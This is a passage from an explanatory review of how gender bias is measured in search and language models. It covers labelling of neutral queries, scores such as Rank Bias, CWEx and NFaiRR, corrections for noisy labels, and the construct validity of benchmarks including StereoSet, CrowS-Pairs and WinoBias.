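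For the top ten passages, the simpler score was 0.039 for BM25, an older method that matches the words of the query, and 0.056 for BERT-Base, a neural model. This means the share of passages containing male words was 3.9 and 5.6 percentage points higher than the share containing female words. The score based on word counts was 0.076 for BM25 and 0.096 for BERT-Base. Across all versions of the score, the neural models were more biased towards men than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons.

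The positive sign is harder to interpret than the order of the models. Taking 500 queries from each end fixed the mix of male-leaning and female-leaning results in the pool, regardless of the mix in ordinary searches. The formula also doesn't adjust for how many more male words than female ones the whole collection contains, as the researchers acknowledge. So 5.6 points isn't an estimate of how far a typical search leans. A model outside the original seven may also appear less biased on these queries, because they weren't chosen for its most extreme results.

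Pooling also lowered the share of neutral queries, which makes labelling mistakes matter more. Results are often skewed because the query is about a man or a woman. In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled queries, which was right 85.6% of the time, and ran it on 51,827 other queries from the same source. It labelled 48,200 of them (93%) as neutral, compared with only 47% of the pooled set.

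If workers labelled 5% of gendered queries as non-gendered and made no other mistakes, about 104 gendered queries would end up in the "non-gendered" set of the pooled queries, making up 6% of it. With the same error rate, gendered queries would make up only about 0.4% of the "non-gendered" set of the ordinary queries.

Mislabelled queries, that 6%, probably explain some of BERT-Base's lean towards men, but not most of it. Of the queries that workers labelled male or female, 62% were male. If the missed queries had the same mix, and every result for them contained only words of the matching gender, they would account for at most 1.4 points of the 5.6-point lean. They would have to make up about 24% of the set to produce the whole lean. If they were all about men, 6% would be enough. The missed queries probably do lean male, since a worker can easily miss the gender in a query like "what did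 faraday discover", and most people famous enough to go by their surname alone are men. But it is extreme to assume that every result contains only words of the matching gender, so these estimates probably overstate the effect of the missed queries.

The 174 queries without a majority are a smaller problem. If the researchers had kept them all as non-gendered, they would have made up 9% of the set. These are presumably the most ambiguous queries, so leaving them out keeps *e* down, but the score then doesn't measure how the models handle them.

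Two postdoctoral researchers rechecked the 1,765 queries for *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021), asking of each one whether it was really non-gendered and whether biased results for it would be socially problematic. Both researchers answered yes to both questions for 215 queries, including "how important is a governor?" and "when do babies start eating whole foods". The published total combines the two questions, so it doesn't show how many of the crowd workers' labels the researchers would have overturned.

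Details get lost as other researchers reuse the set. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, tested a method of reducing bias on the 1,765 queries. It lowered Rank Bias for the top ten passages, measured by word counts, from 0.064 to 0.053. They describe the set as the queries left after removing those with explicit gender terms, and don't mention that the queries came from the most skewed results. A reader would naturally take the scores to describe ordinary searches. They also print the formula as female minus male, which would make their positive scores indicate a lean towards women. Their figures for the older models are close to the original ones, so the sign is probably an error in the text.

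### What happens to neutral texts in the score

A passage without gendered words adds zero to Rank Bias. In other scores it earns credit, so the neutral label matters more. Mousavian and colleagues sampled 20 of the 1,765 queries and 20 of the 215, had workers label the top ten passages from four ranking methods, and scored the methods with a formula of their own, CWEx (Class-wise Weighted Exposure):

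CWEx = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

Exposure is a group's share of readers' attention, assuming that attention falls with rank. The passage at rank *i* gets a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.29 in tenth. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much neutral passages count compared with balance between men and women. A higher score means a fairer ranking.

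These are the results for the 20 queries from the non-gendered set. The last column is NFaiRR, a fairness score that Rekabsaz and colleagues based on a word list.

| Ranking method | CWEx, α = 0.2 | CWEx, α = 0.5 | CWEx, α = 0.7 | NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −0.1366 | 0.0929 | 0.2460 | 0.8779 |
| BERT | −0.0924 | 0.1653 | **0.3371** | 0.9215 |
| MiniLM | **−0.0799** | **0.1698** | 0.3362 | 0.9148 |
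| TinyBERT | −0.1107 | 0.1547 | 0.3317 | **0.9255** |

MiniLM is the fairest model by CWEx at the two lower weights, and BERT is the fairest at 0.7. TinyBERT is the fairest by NFaiRR. All three CWEx columns use the same labels.

Because CWEx changes linearly with α, any two of its values are enough to calculate the neutral exposure and gender gap behind it. BERT gave neutral passages 59.5% of the exposure, and its average gap between men and women within a query was 26.4 points. MiniLM gave neutral passages slightly less exposure, 58.6%, but had a smaller gap, 24.6 points. BERT therefore ranks above MiniLM once α passes about 0.67. TinyBERT had the most neutral exposure, 59.7%, and a gap of 28.8 points, so it would rank first above an α of roughly 0.9. Mousavian and colleagues say that the best α depends on the application, which is reasonable, but a tester who picks α after seeing the results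 can choose which model ranks first.

The differences between methods are also small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. With 20 queries, relabelling one top-ranked passage from neutral to male lowers a method's average neutral exposure by 1.1 points, which is more than the 0.9-point difference between BERT and MiniLM.

Mistakes in opposite directions don't cancel in CWEx as they do in a simple gap. Relabelling one neutral passage as male and another as female lowers neutral exposure twice. If the passages belong to different queries, it can also widen the gap in both, since the formula ignores the direction of each query's gap. Direction matters a lot for BERT, whose results leaned strongly towards male or female on many single queries but nearly balanced out over all 20. Mousavian and colleagues also report a difference of only 0.9 points between BERT's male and female exposure,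 which seems to be the average with the signs kept.

NFaiRR avoids human labels of the passages by counting words. A passage with at most one gendered word gets a neutrality of 1, the maximum. For any other passage:

neutrality = 1 − |male share of gendered words − ½| − |female share of gendered words − ½|

A passage with six feminine words and four masculine ones scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a passage with words of only one gender scores 0. NFaiRR adds up the neutrality scores of the top ten passages, weighted by rank as in CWEx, and divides by the highest total possible from reordering the query's top 200 passages. Its list has 158 words per gender, including first names given to one gender at least 75% of the time in US births. So a man counts as a woman if 80% of the babies given his name were girls.

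The scores can treat the same short text quite differently:

| Text | Rank Bias, word counts | Rank Bias, any word | NFaiRR neutrality | Label for CWEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon said he was late. | 0 | 1 | 1 | Male |
| He said he was late. | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | Male |
| The boy at the clinic with "his mother" | 0 | 0 | 1 | Male, according to a language model |
| The patient is pregnant. | 0 | 0 | 1 | Female or neutral, depending on the annotator |

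The passage about the boy and his mother looks neutral in a word count because its gendered words balance. In NFaiRR, it raises a search engine's fairness score as much as a passage about volcanoes would. In CWEx, with the model's label, it no longer counts as neutral and adds to male exposure instead. The right treatment depends on whether the score is meant to measure a passage's vocabulary or whom the passage describes.

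The first row is harder to defend. Almost any annotator would label a sentence with one "he" as gendered, but NFaiRR counts it as fully neutral. To reduce noise, Rekabsaz and colleagues allowed one gendered word, and this choice builds a labelling rule into the formula.

NFaiRR helps account for bias in the collection itself. The researchers calculated how neutral the results would be if each query's candidate passages were in random order. On the 215 queries, every ranking model they tested was less fair than the random order.

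Some methods were not designed for texts without a gender, so their users have to decide how to handle them. According to Mousavian and colleagues, the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a shared task for search engines, either treated documents of unknown gender as a separate group or ignored them. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adapted an older re-ranking method that balances men and women in the results. In the adapted version, a document without a gender can take one of the top five places only if enough places remain for each gender to reach its minimum number. Labelling a document neutral can therefore lower its rank in the results.

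### Corrections from research on fairness to people

Researchers who measure fairness between groups often have to guess who belongs to which group. US lenders, for example, are not allowed to ask car loan applicants about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) examines what equal treatment of the guessed groups implies for the real ones, and how to train classifiers when only the guesses are available. Other work tries to correct the fairness measurement, and most of its methods could be applied to gender labels on texts.

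*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why guessed labels often exaggerate a gap. In its toy example, a bank approves everyone from a rich neighbourhood and nobody from a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The bank therefore approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 points. If an analyst assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood, the bank approves everyone labelled A and nobody labelled B, so the measured gap is 100 points.

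Annotators' stereotypes can also affect a bias score based on stories. If annotators guess the main character's gender from the job when a story is unclear, they may label engineers as male and nurses as female. When the test then measures how closely job and gender go together, the model's score partly reflects the annotators' stereotypes.

The proposed remedy is to count in fractions. Each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, which gives the correct gap of 40 points. For texts, the fractions could come from the share of annotators who chose each label. But the method assumes that, within a neighbourhood, the bank's decisions are unrelated to group. In another example, the bank slightly favours B among people in the same neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but hard labels give 46 and fractions give about 18. On about 17 million real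 mortgage applications, hard labels overstated the gaps between racial groups, and fractions understated them.

Analysts often label only the people whose group they are fairly sure of, and drop everyone else. In the mortgage data, raising the required certainty from 50% to 90% increased the unclassified share from 6.5% to 63%, and the exaggeration tended to grow too. Keeping only confidently labelled texts may therefore make a bias score less accurate.

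Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, found a similar problem in rankings where only some of the items have a group label. Removing the unlabelled items, which moves the rest up, consistently made the rankings look less fair than they were. Part of the reason is probably that short lists are seldom balanced, since a list of three, for example, can't be half women and half men.

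They corrected this by choosing items to label at random, with known probabilities, and dividing each labelled item's contribution by its probability of selection. An item with a one-in-five chance of selection therefore counts as five. They tested this on 800 simulated search systems with 10% of the labels. The typical error in measuring the protected group's exposure was 0.034, compared with 0.141 when they dropped the unlabelled items. The method suits a project that can label only some of its items. It can't correct for texts dropped because annotators disagreed, since nobody knows how likely each text was to get a majority, and that probability surely depends on what the text says.

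If the labels are complete but sometimes wrong, it is possible to correct the totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 to language models that grade answers as right or wrong. Rewritten for gender labels, it is:

corrected male share = (measured male share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of male texts that the labeller calls male, and the false alarm rate is the share of other texts that it calls male. Both rates come from a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose the labeller calls 26% of texts male and 11% female, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% for each label. Correcting for these errors changes the shares to 28% and 8%, so the gap grows from 15 percentage points to 20.

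The correction needs a lot of human labels to be precise. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a fairly weak labeller, about 200 labels give a confidence interval just under 10 points wide. The gap in MSMGenderBias is only 3.5 points, much smaller than that interval. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so narrowing it to 2 points would take about 5,000.

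The formula also assumes that the human labels are right, that any disagreement over them has been resolved, and that the two rates are the same in the sample as in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the hit rate is close to the false alarm rate, because the denominator is then nearly zero. Reusing the rates for a different model is also risky, because a labeller will make more mistakes when a model writes "the chauffeur" throughout than when it writes "he".

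False alarms matter most when a label is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content that breaks a platform's rules. Bigdeli and colleagues' classifier labelled 1,405 of the 51,827 queries female. If it had wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral queries female, those mistakes would make up about a third of the 1,405. According to the paper on rule-breaking content, the correction goes wrong if mistakes are more common in the items that people see most. Rank-weighted scores like CWEx would have this problem if top-ranked passages were harder to label than the rest.

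Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, use methods that estimate each group's share directly instead of labelling individuals. In five sets of experiments, including some where the population had changed since training, these methods measured gaps more accurately than hard labels or fractions did. Some estimated the gap well even though they were poor at guessing any one person's group. This fits the arithmetic for outputs, where many mistakes can cancel out. The methods still need some data with trusted labels. They could help count a model's outputs but not choose neutral inputs, because a tester has to know which individual queries are neutral.

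Whether to guess an unclear label or leave it blank may depend on what the label is for. *FairSplit* (2026) trains image classifiers to treat groups equally. On a set of celebrity photographs, the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions was 52.8 without the method. The method cut this to 28.0 with 30% of the group labels missing, but the difference was 53.1 with 30% of them wrong. For training, a blank was therefore much better than a wrong guess. But the experiment removed labels at random, whereas annotators leave blanks on the difficult texts.

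Even when the error rates are unknown, a tester can calculate how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for tools that predict reoffending, and finds conditions under which the true disparity could be the opposite of the observed one. The doubtful labels in that case are the recorded outcomes, not the groups. For labelled texts, a male–female gap reverses if *b* exceeds *a* by more than (M − F)/N, which is 31/636, or 4.9%, for MSMGenderBias.

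## Whether gender-bias datasets measure what they claim to

Even with correct labels and careful arithmetic, a score can measure something other than gender bias. Most tests with neutral inputs rest on an argument like this:

1. The inputs carry no information about anyone's gender.
2. Any gender in the responses therefore comes from the system.
3. A score that counts gender in the responses therefore measures the system's gender bias.

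### From neutral inputs to a bias score

A text without pronouns or gendered nouns can still suggest a gender, as Wan and colleagues found with physical descriptions. Such texts are suitable for tests of stereotypes, which are meant to measure these associations. A model that makes every nurse a woman is stereotyping, even if many people do the same. But the associations distort tests of whether a model favours men overall, because the results depend on how many nurses and how many mechanics are among the inputs. Writing "she" after "The patient is pregnant" also shouldn't count as stereotyping, because the inference is nearly always right.

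The wording of a test can also introduce gender into the responses. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss gave six open models prompts about a person with some physical attribute, such as long hair, and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Adding an instruction or a mention of gender typically moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another. When the researchers reworded the prompts of two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, the bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

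The best reply is that the system still produced these responses, and that systems respond differently to the same prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, shifted much less than the other five. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that the gender comes from the system and the prompt together. Gao and Kreiss recommend using varied prompts and reporting the range of scores.

Measuring bias from the gender in a model's responses also requires a standard for what an unbiased model would do. Suppose model A writes 80 of 100 nurses as women, model B writes 95 of 100 as women, and 90% of real nurses are women. Model A is less biased if the standard is an even split, but model B is less biased if the standard is to match the workforce.

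*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) uses the even split, counting a model as unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often to men and women in image captions. The paper argues that nobody knows the true distribution of emotions by gender, and that an even split is a clear, consistent baseline. Not knowing the true distribution doesn't make 50:50 the right one, but readers can apply a different standard if the tester states the baseline and publishes the counts.

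### Construct validity

Social scientists have methods for measuring things that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status or gender bias. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these methods to computer systems. The unobservable thing is called a construct. Researchers operationalize it by choosing something they can observe and assuming how it relates to the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful measures of the construct.

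One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples comes from US hospitals, which use models to pick patients for programmes that give extra care. The models are supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many predict the cost of care instead. Black patients had cost the system much less than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

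Gender labels can measure the wrong thing even when annotators agree perfectly. Suppose researchers want to know how often a model makes engineers men, and they tell annotators to label each story by its first pronoun. One story begins, "The client wanted the bridge finished before she retired, so the engineer worked late." Every annotator labels it female. They also agree on every other story, so kappa is 1. But the label on this story records the client's gender, and the engineer's is not stated. If the first pronoun refers to the client in many stories, the score largely measures the gender of clients.

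Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. Research on bias datasets bears mostly on three of them:

- **Content validity** is whether a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else.
- **Convergent validity** is whether it agrees with other measures of the same construct.
- **Discriminant validity** is whether it avoids tracking a different construct.

They also argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, because people mean different things by "fair". Whether to use an even split or the real workforce is a dispute of this kind, so data on nurses cannot settle it.

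Benchmark developers often neglect these questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds. About half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

### Faults in the test sentences

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked the content of four benchmarks made up of sentence pairs. Crowd workers wrote the pairs in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. In each of these pairs, one sentence is meant to express a stereotype and the other to contradict it or express it less. A model counts as biased if it prefers the stereotypical sentence in more than half of the pairs. Researchers wrote the pairs in WinoBias and Winogender, which test whether a program links "he" or "she" to the right person.

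Four of the researchers read the benchmarks, listed faults and looked for them in samples of 100 pairs, or in all 120 pairs for Winogender.

| Benchmark | No faults | No faults, or only basic ones such as typos |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choice of a word within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, pairs that grammar alone can resolve | 38% | 48% |
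| WinoBias, pairs that need knowledge of the world | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Correcting the spelling would therefore fix few of the pairs. More seriously, for many pairs it is unclear what a model's choice would reveal. The pair in the paper's title starts with someone who likes Norwegian salmon, continues with an exchange student who is good at either drama or football, and supposedly tests for a stereotype about race. Another pair offers "Vince was poor" and "Vince was rich", each followed by "so he had very little money". Any competent model should prefer the first, which counts as the stereotype, because the second makes no sense.

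A pair about gender can fail more subtly. Blodgett and colleagues give the example of a pair that describes a mother as either caring or mean. The harmful stereotype is that mothers are more caring than fathers. A model that prefers "caring" hasn't shown this stereotype, because neither sentence mentions a father.

The audit also depends on judgement. An experienced in-house editor separately checked the same samples and counted each type of fault. In Winogender, the editor's counts total only 7 faults in 120 pairs, whereas the researchers found faults in 42% of the pairs, or about 50. The editor's published counts omit a few types of fault, but the disagreement is still large. Blodgett and colleagues regard the editor's counts as minimums, since people notice different faults. The conclusion about CrowS-Pairs is much safer, because the editor's counts total 163 faults in about 100 pairs.

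StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also cover race, religion and other topics, so these percentages don't apply specifically to their gender pairs. A count of faults also doesn't show how much they affect the scores. If the faults were random, their effects might cancel out over hundreds of pairs.

### Cleaned datasets that still disagree

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether cleaning the sentences makes the scores agree. They took the 462 gender pairs from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and had an expert check them against Blodgett and colleagues' list of faults, without knowing which dataset each pair came from. The expert edited pairs so that only the gender differed and removed those that couldn't be fixed, such as a pair about a young or old grandfather, which is about age. This left 410 pairs.

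The researchers then scored 19 versions of four small, older models on both datasets, including some that other researchers had trained to be less biased. If both datasets measure the same thing, the models should rank in a similar order on each. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, was 0.33 with the original pairs and 0.45 with the cleaned ones.

A model's score could differ a lot between datasets. ALBERT-large preferred the stereotype in 50.3% of the CrowS-Pairs items, almost exactly the ideal 50%, but in 62.2% of the StereoSet items. A developer who used only CrowS-Pairs would have concluded that the model was unbiased.

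Zakizadeh and Pilehvar traced part of the disagreement to the kinds of stereotype in each dataset. They sorted the pairs into personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, roles and behaviours, and physical characteristics. Roles and behaviours made up 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22% of StereoSet. When the researchers weighted the four kinds equally, the correlation rose to 0.67.

That can't be the full explanation. A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other, and ALBERT-large still scored 51.7% on one dataset and 61.0% on the other. When the datasets were compared on one kind of stereotype at a time, the correlation was 0.79 for personality traits but only 0.30 for roles and behaviours. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, because there were only 19 models and many were closely related.

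Two datasets about different stereotypes need not agree, and may both be valid, but then neither score alone should be called the model's gender bias. A narrower label, such as "stereotypes about women's and men's roles", would be easier to defend.

### How a dataset's composition changes the score

The mix of people in a dataset can matter as much as the mix of stereotypes. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a model to predict people's occupations from their biographies and tested it on three versions of the same test set. One kept the original mix of women and men, in which over 90% of the nurses were women. The other two had equal numbers of women and men in each profession. The researchers repeated some biographies to balance one version and removed some to balance the other.

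With the same model, several measures of bias hardly changed between the original and balanced sets, but others changed a lot. One of these was the gap in precision between women and men. Precision for nurses is the share of people labelled "nurse" who are nurses. In the original set, the gap favoured women more in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.71). In the balanced sets, this relationship reversed, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.89.

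For example, suppose a model recognises 80% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses. It also wrongly labels as nurses 18 of the 900 women in other jobs (2%) and 9 of the 900 men in other jobs (1%).

| Test set | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 90 female nurses, 10 male | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| 50 female nurses, 50 male | 40 of 58 (69%) | 40 of 49 (82%) |

The model wrongly labels women as nurses twice as often as it does men. But in the first test set its precision is lower for men, because that set contains so few male nurses.

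Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, which are better for finding out what associations a model has learned. But a hospital that sorts real applications will receive few from male nurses, so an unbalanced set better predicts the errors it will see. Discarding biographies of unclear gender can also change the gender balance of a test set, which can change some of the scores.

Another of their experiments measured how easily gender could be extracted from a model's internal representations of text. Across models trained in different ways, this measure was clearly related to bias in predicting occupations when the researchers calculated both from the biographies. R squared, the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, was 0.57. When they used WinoBias sentences to measure the internal representations instead, the relationship disappeared (R squared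 0.03).

### When a model writes the dataset

A dataset's content also depends on who chooses it. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, compared benchmarks that people and GPT-3.5 Turbo built from the same survey answers, in which Jewish and LGBTQ+ people described stereotypes they had encountered. People with relevant experience picked out the stereotypes for one version of each benchmark, and GPT-3.5 Turbo picked them out for the other. The researchers put both sets of stereotypes into the same sentence templates and used the results to score older language models.

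The scores from the two versions were moderately related for antisemitism, with an R squared of 0.73. For bias against LGBTQ+ people, the R squared was 0.14, and for the part about lesbians it was zero.

The model's mistakes help explain the difference. In the LGBTQ+ data, 31% of the stereotypes it extracted weren't in the survey answer, and 6% were the opposite of what the person had written. For lesbians, 29% were the opposite. Some of them had described being catcalled, and the model turned this into "Lesbians catcall others".

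Current models would probably misread far fewer answers. These datasets also don't label text as male, female or neutral, so they are only indirect evidence about gender labels. But the comparison isolates the effect of who picked out the stereotypes unusually well, because the surveys and templates were the same. Changing only that step made the scores for one group almost unrelated.

### Newer models and benchmarks

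Benchmarks disagree on newer models too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. The benchmarks meant to measure bias often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders.

The researchers also compared tests of gender bias with tests of racial bias. They found that the gender part of one benchmark agreed more with its own race part than with the gender part of another benchmark. For example, the gender questions in BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios, agreed more with BBQ's race questions than with the gender questions in DecodingTrust. If all the gender tests measured the same thing, their gender parts should have agreed more with each other. The format of a test thus seems to affect the ranking more than the group it is about.

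BBQ's accuracy score also lacks discriminant validity. It agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In an example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often. Accuracy is often the only bias result they publish for a new commercial model, so better reasoning could be mistaken for less bias.

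Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any particular one is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that bias may have several dimensions that aren't correlated, in which case valid tests of different dimensions would disagree. Their findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

### Whether templates avoid the problem

Some researchers avoid much of the labelling by building sentences from templates. A typical WinoBias sentence is "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face", which also has a version with "him". The people who wrote the sentence chose the pronoun, so nobody has to decide whether it is gendered or which version is feminine. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, templates give precise control over wording and demographic terms. If a program does better on one version than the other,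 the pronoun must be involved, because it is the only difference between them.

Blodgett and colleagues' audit partly supports this argument. Templates make the explicit gender label reliable. WinoBias and Winogender had far fewer faults than the crowd-written benchmarks, and the editor found only one wrong or ambiguous label in the WinoBias sample.

Critics reply that the judgement is now made in choosing the occupations and sentences. WinoBias and Winogender classify jobs using US labour statistics, though people all over the world write the English that models learn from. Winogender pairs each occupation with a second person who is supposed to have no gender association, but Blodgett and colleagues think one of them, "homeowner", does have one. In a WinoBias sentence, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up "because she was stronger". A program that gets this wrong might associate either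 labourers or strength with men, and the score doesn't show which. When Belem and colleagues filtered WinoBias for words associated with a gender, only about a quarter of the pairs remained.

Bias scores also depend on the choice of template. Orgad and Belinkov cite Delobelle and colleagues, who found little correlation between scores from different templates.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) had three people and an expert judge which sentence in each pair from WinoBias, Winogender and GenderLex was more biased, and a majority vote decided. Annotators disagreed most on GenderLex, with an average kappa of 0.51, probably because it has many rare occupations. Annotators who didn't know what a demographer does, for example, could ask the expert. This prevents random guesses, but it also means that some of the agreement comes from the expert's advice.

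Templates also test only a narrow part of what models do. *ProText* (2026) argues that most existing benchmarks, including those built from templates, are poorly suited to studying the text that models generate. A model could match every pronoun in WinoBias to the right person and still write stories in which nearly all the engineers are men.

Templates solve the problem of labelling explicit gender, at least for short English sentences, but researchers still have to decide which jobs, stereotypes and situations should represent gender bias.

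### What four remedies would fix

Researchers have proposed many ways to improve bias tests. Four of them deal directly with ambiguous labels:

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| State the definition of "neutral" and of bias | Readers comparing scores that measure different things | Bad sentences and wrong labels |
| Release each annotator's labels | Majority votes that hide disagreement | Rules that every annotator followed but that measure the wrong thing |
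| Report scores under several schemes | Conclusions that depend on one debatable choice | Faults that all the schemes share |
| Label explicit and suggested gender separately | A "neutral" label that mixes two meanings | Disagreement about what a text suggests |

Stating the definition takes very little effort, and the other remedies depend on it. Blodgett and colleagues argue that researchers need to describe a construct clearly before they can measure it. If StereoSet's developers had written down what counts as a racial stereotype, they might have noticed that most of their items on race were about nationalities. *Measuring what Matters* offers developers a checklist for this kind of work.

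Individual labels are most useful when annotators disagree. In the example of the engineer and the client, every annotator followed the same bad rule, so the individual labels would not reveal the mistake. A reader could find it only by looking at the instructions and the stories.

Separate labels for explicit and suggested gender take more work, but they make it easy to report scores under several schemes. Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs without explicit gender, of which 600 also suggest no gender to readers. Model A's responses lean male by 12 points on all 1,000 inputs and by 10 points on the 600. Model B's lean male by 15 points on all 1,000 and by 4 points on the 600. Model A therefore looks less biased on the full set but more biased on the smaller one. Together, the scores suggest that model A makes people men by default, while most of model B's lean comes from stereotypes.

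*BiAxisBias* (2026) similarly varies the wording and format of questions while keeping the stereotypes the same. It draws on multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under many defensible choices and check whether the conclusion holds. For gender labels, a tester could start with two or three definitions of "neutral". If a model looks biased under all of them, it matters much less which definition is right.

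None of the four remedies would show whether a bias score is related to harm to people who use the system. To find out, a tester has to compare the score with the system's results in a real task. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers, mostly on methods for reducing gender bias, and found that about a third measured only the models' internal representations. They suggest measuring, for example, how often a program that filters CVs overlooks qualified women compared with qualified men. The program's developer could then check whether the model with the better bias score also has the smaller gap between those two rates.
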